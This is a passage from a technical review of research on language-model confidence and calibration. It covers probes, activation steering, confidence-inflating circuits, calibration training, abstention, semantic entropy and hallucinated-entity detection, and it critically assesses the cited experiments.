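The vector's transfer to post-trained models shows that the direction controlling stated confidence survives post-training, but it is little evidence of whether the accuracy direction does. Miao and Ungar take the transfer as a sign that post-training preserves the confidence signal and that the output merely fails to reflect it. However, they built the vector from differences between replies to the same question, so it carries no information about which questions the model gets right.

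A third prompt asked for a rating and a solution together. Under this prompt, the average difference in hidden states between high- and low-confidence replies pointed away from the average difference between accurate and inaccurate ones, with a cosine as low as −0.63. The cosine had reached +0.26 when the prompt asked for the rating alone. The researchers call this "reasoning contamination", but their joint prompt asks for the rating first, and they recorded the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Written reasoning therefore can't be the cause, though the instruction to solve the problem evidently changes how the model prepares its rating.

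Finally, they used steering to correct the model's stated confidence. They used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of answering each question correctly, and calibrated the estimate with isotonic regression on labelled examples. They then chose the steering strength that would, on average, make the model state the calibrated estimate. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These are reductions by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6, a wider range than the 4 to 7 that Miao and Ungar give.

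The calibration comes from the probe and its labels, and steering only copies the result into the model's reply. Displaying the probe's estimate would take less computation, since the method averages 50 steered ratings per question. Steering is more useful as a test of mechanism, because it shows that one direction can set the stated number without further training.

### The components that raise the number

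Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two post-trained models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answer questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. They looked for the heads and blocks that push this number up.

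They needed a quantity that responds smoothly to changes inside the network, so they measured the model's preference for high numbers over low ones just before it writes the rating:

$$D=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c\in H}z_c-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c\in L}z_c$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of the first token of the number $c$, $H$ contains six numbers from 70 to 99, and $L$ contains six from 0 to 30. For each wrong answer the model gave, they made a second prompt with the true answer in its place. They then kept the cases in which this change sharply lowered $D$, meaning the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the true one.

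They scored every connection between components on these pairs. The score for the connection from component $a$ to component $b$ is

$$\mathrm{score}(a\to b)=\bigl(\mathrm{out}_a^{\text{own}}-\mathrm{out}_a^{\text{true}}\bigr)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{\partial D}{\partial\,\mathrm{in}_b}\bigg|_{x_k}$$

The first factor is the change in $a$'s output between the two prompts. The second is how strongly $D$ responds to $b$'s input, averaged over $m=5$ points $x_k$ between the two prompts. A connection gets a high score if $a$'s output changes a lot and the change affects the rating.

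This score is an approximation, so Zhao and colleagues tested it by intervening on the model. Removing the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, under 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of $D$. They then replaced the output of one component at a time with its output from the other prompt. Several early feed-forward blocks had high scores, but replacing any one of them had no effect. The components that had an effect individually were in the middle and late layers. In Qwen they were mostly feed-forward blocks from layer 24 of 36 onward, and in Llama the largest effect came from one attention head in layer 14 of 28. Mostly the same components appeared on all three question sets, so they are unlikely to depend on one kind of question.

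In a control on Qwen, the researchers tried four kinds of replacement for the model's answer. For example, when the model had given Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", the replacements were the true answer ("politician"), another wording of it, a plausible wrong answer ("priest") and an unrelated phrase ("board game"). Across all cases, the four kinds lowered $D$ by 8.50, 8.24, 7.71 and 8.68, respectively. The researchers had selected cases in which the true answer lowered $D$, but that selection didn't require wrong answers to lower it by a similar amount. These components seem to raise confidence in the answer the model gave, whether or not it was right.

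The stated number may still depend on whether the answer is correct. In other cases, the true answer raised $D$, and the same analysis found a different set of components that included none of the first set's top ten. The paper doesn't study base models, so its suggestion that post-training strengthens the confidence-raising components is untested.

To lower the ratings, Zhao and colleagues subtracted the average difference between the two prompts from the outputs of the top ten components. On PopQA, Llama's ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.063 at a strength of 0.5 and to 0.020 at 0.6. But the Brier score rose from 0.146 to 0.161 between those two strengths, so the extra steering almost certainly made the ratings worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The gains were smaller on MMLU, where ECE fell from 0.171 to 0.074 for Llama and from 0.281 to 0.188 for Qwen.

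Platt scaling, a simple output correction that fits a multiplier and a shift to labelled scores, worked better than the circuit edits, with a lower ECE in all four settings where Zhao and colleagues compared them. On NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches, Llama's ECE was 0.036 with Platt scaling and 0.088 with the best edit. They present their edits as evidence about the mechanism, not as a better calibration method, and the comparison supports that more modest claim.

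### Teaching a model to state the probe's estimate

If a model's hidden states contain a good estimate of its accuracy but its stated confidence comes from elsewhere, training might teach the model to state that estimate. Xi and colleagues tested this with a method called Probe-SD. They sampled 20 responses to each trivia question from Qwen3-14B and scored each response with their correctness probe. They then replaced every confidence figure in a response with the probe's score, leaving the answer and the rest of the reasoning unchanged. Another model filtered out responses whose wording no longer fitted the new number. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the edited responses.

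The table compares the result with other ways of obtaining confidence. All training and fitting used TriviaQA, and the last two columns show averages over three other sets of factual questions.

| Confidence from Qwen3-14B | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original, rescaled by isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
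| Trained on sampled accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Probe-SD | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe-SD, one average score per question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| Probe-SD, starting from the reasoning model | 0.031 | 0.135 | 0.774 |

Rescaling works on TriviaQA but transfers poorly to other datasets. Fine-tuning on the same responses without replacing the numbers left ECE on the other datasets at 0.522, so the gain comes from the probe's scores. The last row is the most relevant to post-training because the reasoning model, though already post-trained, learned to state the probe's estimate almost as well as the base model did.

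Probe scores rank responses and also give each one a value. To separate the ranking from the values, Xi and colleagues trained two hybrid models. One used the ranking from sampled accuracy with values from the probe, and the other used the probe's ranking with values from sampled accuracy.

Training on the probe's values alone halved ECE on TriviaQA, from 0.096 to 0.047, but ECE on the other sets barely changed (0.228 and 0.233). Training on the probe's order alone lowered ECE on the other sets to 0.145, about 70% of the way to Probe-SD's 0.113. Order can matter for calibration because the model gets about 73% of TriviaQA questions right but only 26% of the others. A model that has learned which questions to doubt therefore lowers its confidence on the other sets, which contain many more of them. Questions the model almost never answers correctly accounted for 92% of the difference in Brier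 score between training on sampled accuracy and training on the probe's order.

Training on sampled accuracy produced a worse model than training on the probe's scores, even though sampled accuracy is the more accurate label. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they depend only on the hidden state. Some of the variation in sampled accuracy isn't reflected in the hidden state, so the model can only memorize it for each training question. Consistent with this, the trained models fit the probe's ordering more closely. But the probe's scores might be easier for any model to learn, perhaps because they follow features of the question text. Training a different model on the same scores would help separate these explanations. The hybrid experiment covers only Qwen3-14B.

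A probe may not be necessary. ConfTuner, an earlier method, trains only the final confidence figure, using a version of the Brier score on right-or-wrong labels. In the same comparison, it had a higher AUROC (0.815) and a slightly higher ECE (0.125) than Probe-SD on the other sets. However, about 22% of its responses also mention a confidence in the reasoning, and in 28% of those the final figure differs from it by more than 20 points, compared with 0.1% for Probe-SD.

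Neither the probe nor the trained model detects firm misconceptions. On multiple-choice questions, when Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer in every order of the options, the probe still gave that answer an average score of 0.67.

### A score at the end or a marker during the reasoning

Reinforcement learning can also train stated confidence without a probe. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, asked a model to finish each response with a confidence $p$ and rewarded it with $2p-p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If the model's true chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is

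$$q(2p-p^2)-(1-q)p^2=2pq-p^2$$

The expected reward is largest at $p=q$, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of being right. Unlike the reward models of 2024, this reward gives no credit for unjustified confidence.

Accuracy changed little, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of errors with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The Brier score fell to 0.166, while a constant forecast of 0.358 would score 0.230, so the trained confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and isn't just lower on average.

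Guo and colleagues also used the logit lens to examine the hidden state at the confidence token. Before training, the late layers favoured high digits for both right and wrong answers. After training, they favoured low digits for many of the wrong ones. The researchers conclude that training sharpened a signal already in the network. That is plausible, but fitting a correctness probe before and after training would test this more directly.

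In a second experiment, a model was trained to write a special marker whenever a reasoning step seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but some of that gain probably comes from formatting, since the share of responses with a proper answer line rose from 59% to almost 100%.

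Unlike a single score at the end, a marker can show where the reasoning became doubtful, and it comes early enough to trigger a search before the model answers. The researchers added a probe on the hidden states around the first marker to decide when to search. On their development questions, this combination flagged 88% of the wrong answers, compared with 15% before training, and 83% of the answers it flagged were wrong. When most answers are wrong, as they were on the six question sets, flagging every answer would also score well on that last measure.

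Training the score left the hidden states at every layer largely similar to those of the original model, while training the marker changed the late layers more and more. This fits the idea that the score draws on information already in the network and the marker requires new behaviour. But the hidden states would also stay similar if the model had learned to state low numbers for questions that merely look hard.

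## Whether internal uncertainty drives hedging and abstention

A correctness probe can show that the hidden states contain information about likely errors, but that information may not affect whether the model answers, hedges or declines. For instance, a probe might pick up the length of a question, because long questions tend to be hard, even if length has no effect on whether the model abstains.

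Three claims about internal uncertainty and abstention need separate evidence. The first is that an internal confidence signal affects whether the model abstains. The second is that this signal tracks whether the model's answers are correct, so that the model mostly withholds answers it would get wrong. The third is that post-training weakened the link between the signal and the model's behaviour. For example, a model could abstain strictly according to a signal that barely predicts its mistakes, which would support the first claim but not the second.

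### What a causal test needs

Activation steering can test whether an internal uncertainty signal affects abstention. If it does, adding the direction that points from doubtful to confident cases should make the model abstain less often, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect.

The questions used to find the direction have to differ from the test questions. They should preferably come from a different data set, since a direction can depend on the wording of one kind of question. The experiment also needs control vectors, because adding any large vector to the hidden states can disrupt a network. A random vector of the same length shows how much disruption alone changes abstention.

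A less obvious risk is that the direction represents the decision to abstain rather than the model's confidence. If researchers build it from cases in which the model leaned toward an "abstain" option, adding it to the hidden states will change abstention even if it is unrelated to confidence. It is safest to build the direction from a task in which the model can't abstain.

### Steering Gemma 3 toward answering

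*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers tested four post-trained models on a four-option version of SimpleQA. In the first phase, the model chose an option and then, in a separate prompt, rated its confidence in that choice. The researchers also recorded the probability of the chosen option and calibrated it with temperature scaling. In the second phase, the model saw the same 1,000 questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.

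They then modelled the chance of abstaining as

$$P(\text{abstain})=\sigma(\beta_0+\beta_C C+\beta_D D)$$

where $C$ is the calibrated probability from the first phase and $D$ is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right. The confidence at which a model abstains half the time is $-(\beta_0+\beta_D D)/\beta_C$. At average difficulty, this is 38% for Gemma 3 27B and about 77% for GPT-4o. In all four models, higher confidence went with less abstention, even after the researchers allowed for difficulty.

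Abstaining barely improved Gemma's accuracy, though. In the second phase it got 41.6% of the questions right and 31.2% wrong, and abstained on the rest. So 57.1% of its answers were right, compared with 55.1% when it had to answer everything. (The published figure of 60.5% divides the right answers by 68.8% of the questions, but the model answered 72.8% of them.)

For the steering test, the researchers measured how far the model preferred its best option to abstaining:

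$$m=\max_{i\in\{1,\dots,4\}}C_i-C_{\text{abstain}}$$

They subtracted the average hidden states for 25 questions with a low $m$ from those for 25 questions with a high $m$, all answered correctly. They then added this difference to the hidden states at the last token of the prompt on 500 other SimpleQA questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of them. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40.

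Accuracy among the answered questions changed much less, from 59.2% under the low-confidence push to 53.7% under the high-confidence one. Per 100 questions, the high-confidence push produced about 30 more right answers and 29 more wrong ones. The answers Gemma had withheld under the low-confidence push were right about half the time, only slightly less often than the answers it gave. Steering changes how often the model abstains, but the model is poor at choosing which questions to abstain on.

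### How much of the effect is confidence

The researchers took the steering direction from the phase that offered the abstain option, and they chose the examples by $m$, which includes the probability of abstaining. They argue that a steering vector should come from the context in which it will be used, but these choices make it hard to tell whether the direction represents confidence or just favours the abstain option.

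Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate the two with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity. They attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift of probability from the abstain option to the real ones, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But Gemma always picks its most probable option, so it abstains exactly when $m$ is negative. The intermediate quantity, the change in $m$, is therefore almost the decision itself. A vector that only made options 1 to 4 more likely relative to option 5 would also score highly on this analysis.

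The experiment compared the steered model with the unsteered model, without a random vector of the same length as a control. The missing control matters less because abstention rose and fell in an orderly way with the strength and sign of the steering, which generic disruption wouldn't usually produce. The vector and the test questions came from the same data set and used the same prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that the direction affects abstention on other data sets or with other prompts.

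In the phase without an abstain option, linear probes on Gemma's layer 37 hidden states just before it answered explained 39% of the variance in its stated confidence and 58% of the variance in the calibrated probability. Adding either score to the hidden states did not noticeably improve predictions of the other. The two scores correlate at only 0.37, so each seems to be a partial readout of a larger state. At the last token of the question, before the model had seen the options, the probes did worse than guessing the average. The signal therefore depends on comparing the options, and the model may not have an equivalent signal on questions without them.

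This state held little information about whether the answer was correct. A correctness probe on the same token had an AUROC of 0.59 at best, compared with 0.63 for the calibrated probability and 0.53 for stated confidence. The part of the probe's output not explained by these two scores predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, about chance. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that abstention follows the model's confidence, not separate internal information about whether its answer is correct.

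But confidence doesn't fully explain abstention either. With both scores controlled for, the hidden states still predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. Controlling for the model's full distribution over the four options lowered this only to 0.75. The paper leaves open whether the extra information is a richer form of doubt or a tendency, largely unrelated to doubt, to decline certain kinds of questions.

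In a final phase, they told the models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold. Higher thresholds produced more abstention, but the models followed the instruction only loosely. When GPT-4o's calibrated confidence was 80%, it still abstained half the time if told to abstain below 46%. Gemma largely ignored the prompt written for GPT-4o, so the researchers replaced it with one of 20 rewordings, chosen by how strongly it made Gemma abstain.

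### Commitment and correctness

A companion paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), separates a model's answer from its decision to commit to it. The model answers a question and rates its confidence before any mention of abstention. Later, given its own answer, it chooses whether to show it to a user or withhold it. The same confidence score can then be given two AUROCs, one for predicting whether the answer is right and one for predicting whether the model withholds it.

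In four non-reasoning models on two question sets, confidence on a ten-label scale was a better predictor of whether the model withheld its answer than of whether the answer was correct, with a median AUROC difference of 0.13. The median difference was 0.02 for the calibrated token probability. Eight reasoning and non-reasoning models showed the same pattern for stated confidence, including on free-form questions. The models still withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in every case, by 3 to 26 percentage points.

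A gap of this size can arise even when stated confidence is an honest estimate. Model A in the hundred-question example is perfectly calibrated, with a confidence of 0.90 on easy questions and 0.40 on hard ones. If it withholds every answer with confidence below 0.5, its confidence predicts the decision with an AUROC of 1 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.77. The gap of 0.23 arises because confidence fully determines the decision, while answers with the same confidence can be right or wrong.

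To address this, Kumaran uses linear regression to remove the part of stated confidence that the calibrated token probability predicts. The remainder still predicted withholding in all eight cases (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). He concludes that part of stated confidence is tied to commitment and independent of whether the answer is correct.

That conclusion needs a further assumption. Suppose stated confidence is an estimate of correctness plus random error, and the model withholds an answer whenever the total falls below a threshold. Subtracting the estimate from stated confidence leaves the error, which is unrelated to whether the answer is right but affects whether the model withholds it. This would produce the same pattern. The results show that stated confidence and the decision to withhold share a component unrelated to correctness. They can't show whether that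 component is a separate readiness to commit or the model is acting on a bad estimate.

### Shared and unique directions

The hidden states of Gemma 4 31B similarly predicted whether the model would abstain better than whether its answer was correct. At the token right after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, a linear probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a correctness probe reached 0.66. Combining the three confidence scores gave about 0.82 for the decision and about 0.66 for correctness. At the end of the question, before the model had seen the options, the decision probe reached only 0.68.

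The decision is unsurprisingly easier to predict than correctness. The model's later computation determines the decision and can use the state the probe reads, while correctness depends on facts the model may not have. The two probes' weights were almost perpendicular (cosine −0.01), but this is weak evidence that the probes use independent information, as Miao and Ungar's work on stated confidence illustrated.

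The steering experiment in the companion paper is better designed in one respect, because the directions come from the phase in which abstaining wasn't an option. Kumaran built one vector from the 100 answers with the highest and the 100 with the lowest stated confidence, and a second from the highest and lowest token probabilities. All of these answers were correct. He then removed from each vector the part that lies along the other. For stated confidence,

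$$w_{\text{stated}}^{\perp}=w_{\text{stated}}-(w_{\text{stated}}\cdot\hat w_{\text{token}})\,\hat w_{\text{token}}$$

where $\hat w_{\text{token}}$ is the token-probability vector scaled to length 1. The cosine between the original vectors was 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers. The squared cosine gives the shared part, so removing it took away between 12% and 23% of each vector's squared length. In Gemma 3 the cosine was about 0.80, which would leave only 36%, and Kumaran didn't attempt the separation there.

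He added these vectors on 200 other questions, when the model was about to decide whether to answer. Pushing toward low confidence along the stated-confidence part alone raised abstention. Pushing the other way lowered it by less, perhaps because Gemma 4 withheld only about 15% of its answers to begin with. The part unique to token probability also shifted the decision, so at least two different directions related to confidence can influence abstention.

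The steering vectors were 12% as long as the hidden state, twice the largest percentage used in the Gemma 3 experiment. The experiment again compared the steered model with the unsteered one, and a random vector of the same length would have been a useful control. The vectors also came only from correct answers, so the experiment tests whether confidence affects abstention, not whether the direction distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

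### Recognising a name and sounding unsure

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examines a narrower signal, whether the model recognizes an entity such as a person or film. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many separate directions called features. It found some features that respond to entities the model can recall facts about, and others that respond to unfamiliar ones. Steering along these features made a chat model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

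The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat tuning made use of a recognition mechanism already in the base model. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a causal test across post-training, and it suggests that the signal is reused rather than lost. But recognising a name is cruder than knowing whether an answer is right. A model may be very familiar with a footballer and still get his birthplace wrong, and a familiarity feature would not detect that error.

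Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* that a single direction in the hidden states largely governs how uncertain a model sounds. How uncertain it sounds is only moderately correlated with semantic entropy, and the mismatch between them predicted false answers better than semantic entropy alone. Steering the model along this direction reduced confidently stated errors. A model can therefore be made to hedge without changing what it knows, and whether the hedge is informative depends on the signal used to set its strength.

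### Reasoning models that hedge more

Training can also change the tone of a model's answers separately from its internal confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared two instruction-tuned models with versions given further supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Another language model rated how decisive each reasoning step sounded, from 0 to 1.

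They compare this rating with two internal scores. One weights the token probabilities in each step using the final layer's hidden states, and carries part of the result forward to the next step. The other measures how peaked the model's next-token distribution is. Neither score is a correctness probe or uses correctness labels. The table gives the averages before and after reasoning training, on competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA).

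| Model and questions | Decisiveness | Score weighted by hidden states | Score from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 0.793, 0.634 | 0.882, 0.881 | 0.775, 0.842 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SuperGPQA | 0.804, 0.463 | 0.841, 0.888 | 0.739, 0.787 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | 0.974, 0.750 | 0.943, 0.927 | 0.964, 0.874 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SuperGPQA | 0.959, 0.584 | 0.911, 0.925 | 0.909, 0.822 |

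Decisiveness fell sharply in all four comparisons, while the score weighted by hidden states barely changed. Gani and colleagues conclude that reasoning training made the models sound more cautious without a matching drop in internal confidence. Both scores support this conclusion for Llama. For Qwen, the token-probability score fell by about 0.09 on both question sets, so some of its extra caution may reflect lower internal confidence.

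Part of the gap has a more ordinary explanation. The reasoning-tuned models write about ten times as much, and their traces contain many remarks such as "wait" and "let me check". A model that has learned to double-check habitually can assign a probability near 1 to "wait" as its next word, which counts as high confidence on a token-based score. These scores measure the model's confidence in its wording, which may have little to do with its confidence in the answer.

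The comparison also leaves out accuracy, so it can't show whether the hedging was misplaced. A 7-billion-parameter model with a decisiveness of 0.96 on graduate-level questions was probably already overconfident. In the same paper, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model answered 40% of the SuperGPQA questions correctly with an average decisiveness of 0.74. More hedging might bring a model's tone closer to its accuracy even if its internal scores stay high.

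Comparing rankings avoids having to match two different scales. In Gani and colleagues' main tests on reasoning models, steps that sounded more decisive tended to have more peaked token distributions, with a rank correlation of 0.445. Decisiveness correlated less with the score weighted by hidden states (0.210) and with how consistently the model produced the same step when resampled (0.163). Prompts that told the models to express their confidence faithfully, including one that said they had good insight into it, had roughly no effect on how well tone matched internal confidence. This evidence is all correlational, because the study didn't intervene on the hidden states.

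### Whether post-training weakened the link

The steering results make it likely that confidence-related signals affect abstention, at least in two Gemma models on multiple-choice trivia. In the same experiments, those signals tracked correctness only weakly, perhaps partly because SimpleQA is hard and the models often chose between options without knowing the answer. Xi and colleagues found with a trivia probe that hidden states can hold far more information about correctness on other questions, but they did not steer along the probe's direction to test whether the model uses that information when it declines to answer.

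The claim that post-training weakened the link remains untested. Kumaran's two papers examine only post-trained models. He suggests that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning may reward signals that regulate caution without tying them closely to correctness, but notes that his experiments don't identify the cause. Gani and colleagues compare models before and after training, but their starting models were already instruction-tuned.

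It is also unclear how to interpret a weaker link between internal uncertainty and abstention. Base models rarely decline to answer unless the prompt shows them how, so post-training may have created most of the link it supposedly weakened. Developers could also have changed how uncertain a model must be before it abstains, without changing its internal uncertainty signal. Across the four models in the first study, abstention ranged from 27% to 82% on the same questions. The prompt also affects abstention. In the companion paper, GPT-4o withheld 72% of its SimpleQA answers under the cautious prompt and 35% under a neutral one.

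A proper test could compare the Olmo 2 base model with its later checkpoints. Researchers would give every checkpoint the same worked examples of answering and declining, and use questions with no option to abstain to find a correctness direction in each. They would then steer each checkpoint along its direction on a different data set, using steering vectors of equal relative length and random vectors as controls. If post-training weakened the effect of internal uncertainty on abstention, the same amount of steering would change abstention less in later checkpoints, even where a probe could still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If post-training only moved the threshold for abstaining, steering would still change abstention about as much, but the overall abstention rate would shift.

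## One forward pass instead of many samples

A system that withholds doubtful answers has to score every answer, so the computation each score takes matters as well as its accuracy. Agreement among sampled answers is often a good score, but the model has to answer each question many times. Ten extra answers of 20 tokens each take 200 extra forward passes, one for each token. A linear probe only needs a weighted sum over a hidden state the model has already computed.

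### Semantic entropy with ten samples

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) target answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. A model without a firm answer tends to give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly.

Suppose we ask a model which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics and sample ten answers. Six name St. Louis, in three different wordings, two name Chicago, one names Paris and one names London.

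The second step groups answers with the same meaning. A separate language model judges whether one answer implies another, and two answers share a group only if each implies the other. "It's St. Louis" and "St. Louis hosted them" belong together, but "A city in Missouri" would get its own group because it doesn't imply St. Louis. Here the groups have six, two, one and one members.

The third step computes the entropy of the group sizes. With $n_k$ answers in group $k$ and $N$ answers in total,

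$$H=-\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\ln\frac{n_k}{N}$$

which gives 1.09 in this example. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give $\ln 10\approx2.30$. If the three wordings of "St. Louis" occurred three times, twice and once, entropy over the raw text would be 1.70, because it would treat differences in wording as doubt.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of entropy. A model that names the same city 90% of the time gives ten matching answers in 35% of cases ($0.9^{10}$), and the estimated entropy is then 0.

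Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, estimate that semantic entropy takes 5 to 10 times as much compute as an ordinary answer. Grouping ten answers adds as many as 45 pairwise comparisons. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports a Bayesian estimator that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. That would cut ten samples to about six, which still takes several times the compute of one answer.

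### Predicting the entropy from one hidden state

Kossen and colleagues trained a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single answer. For each training question, they recorded a hidden state from one ordinary answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They split the entropies into high and low groups and fitted a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state. The method needs no reference answers. It requires repeated sampling only for training, and training on 2,000 questions takes as much sampling as running semantic entropy on 2,000 questions.

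The probes separated high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did nearly as well from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. The highest values are partly misleading because one of the four datasets, a biomedical one, contains many yes-or-no questions. The answers to these can have only a few different meanings, so a probe can do well by recognizing the type of question.

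A second test is more convincing. The researchers gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data included no passages.

Kossen and colleagues compared how well these entropy probes and correctness probes trained on the same number of questions detected errors. On the kind of question used for training, the two performed about equally, with differences in AUROC from −0.020 to +0.028 across six combinations of model and answer length. When trained on one dataset and tested on the others, the entropy probes had a higher AUROC in all six combinations, by 0.022 to 0.105. Sampling detected errors better than either kind of probe.

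They suggest that entropy transfers better because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world. Their labels may also explain part of the gap, because they graded short answers by word overlap with the reference answer. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Signals to Transfer* that correctness probes trained on labels of this kind do worse than probes trained on a language model's judgements. With short answers, the entropy probes' advantage was 0.077 to 0.105 for the three smallest models, compared with 0.062 for Llama 3 70B, whose longer answers GPT-4o graded. The models differ too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

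### The path through the layers

The probes so far use the hidden state at one layer, or a few layers joined together. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, measure how the hidden state got there. At each layer $\ell$, the feed-forward block adds a vector $m_\ell$ to the hidden state. The researchers track the running total $s_\ell=m_1+\dots+m_\ell$ at the last token of the prompt and describe its path with eleven geometric features per layer. One of them compares the distance covered with the length of the path:

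$$\text{coherence}_\ell=\frac{\lVert s_\ell\rVert}{\sum_{k\le\ell}\lVert m_k\rVert}$$

It is 1 if every update points in the same direction, 0.71 after two perpendicular updates of equal length, and 0 if two equal updates cancel. Other features measure how sharply the path turns, how much of its length falls in the early layers, and whether an update points toward the final total or away from it.

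A sparse logistic regression then predicts errors from these features and from their products with the probability of the chosen option. The eleven features are computed at every layer, and two of them are identical, so a 32-layer model has 320 distinct features, or 640 with the products. This is still far fewer than the number of values in 32 hidden states.

Eusebi and colleagues score the method by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, they sort the answers from most to least confident, find the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and average these rates. A lower AURC is better. In the hundred-question example, Model A's AURC is about 18 on a scale of 0 to 100. Model C gives every answer the same confidence score, so its AURC equals its error rate, 35.

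The tests covered nine post-trained models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on five multiple-choice datasets. The trajectory probe had a lower AURC than the probability of the chosen option in 41 of the 45 model-dataset pairs. The largest reduction was 21.8 points, for Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, but the median reduction on MMLU was 2.0 points. On HaluSum, a dataset about document summaries, the median reduction was 16.5 points. The table gives AURC for Llama 3.1 8B.

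| Score | MMLU | HaluSum |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen option | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Trajectory features | 22.7 | 21.1 |
| Probe on the hidden states of all layers | 24.6 | 13.0 |

In 24 of the 45 cases, the trajectory probe matched or beat the probe that uses all hidden states, and in 15 it was more than 2 points worse. The trajectory probe improves most over the output on HaluSum, but the full hidden states can do much better still there, so its features lose some of the available information.

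The comparison with the output also lacks a baseline that corrects the probabilities for each answer letter. A model that favours one letter can give it high probability whether or not it is right, and a fitted correction might recover part of the ranking. Eusebi and colleagues do show that the probability of the chosen option ranks answers at near chance within most narrow bands of confidence, but any score looks weak within a band where it barely varies.

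The pattern that predicts errors also depends on the task. On HaluSum, large updates in late layers that diverge from the sum of earlier updates predict errors, while on a reading-comprehension dataset the signal is weaker and spread across the layers. The researchers fitted a separate probe for each model and dataset, each on about 8,000 graded questions.

### Invented names and dates in long answers

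A long answer can contain thirty claims, some right and some wrong, so one score for the whole answer isn't very useful. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) score every token as the model writes it. They look for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text.

To get labels, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet find the entities in each answer and check them with web searches. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84%. In a separate test with 904 planted errors, the procedure caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. They then trained a linear probe near the end of the network, and a version that also adjusts the model through LoRA. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. The table gives AUROC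 for the post-trained Llama 3.3 70B.

| Score | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The medical questions come from HealthBench, which the researchers kept out of training, although the training questions also covered medicine. The trivia results are inflated because the test keeps only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or in none. For Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy scored higher than the linear probe on trivia (0.94 against 0.92).

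The probe saves much more compute here than it does for short answers. To compute semantic entropy for one entity, the researchers cut the text just before it and sampled ten continuations, so an answer with thirty entities needs 300. The probe needs none, so a system can stop the model in the middle of a sentence. Semantic entropy may also work poorly for this task. After "She was born in", a model might continue with a city in some samples and a year in others, so the samples would disagree even if the model had both facts right.

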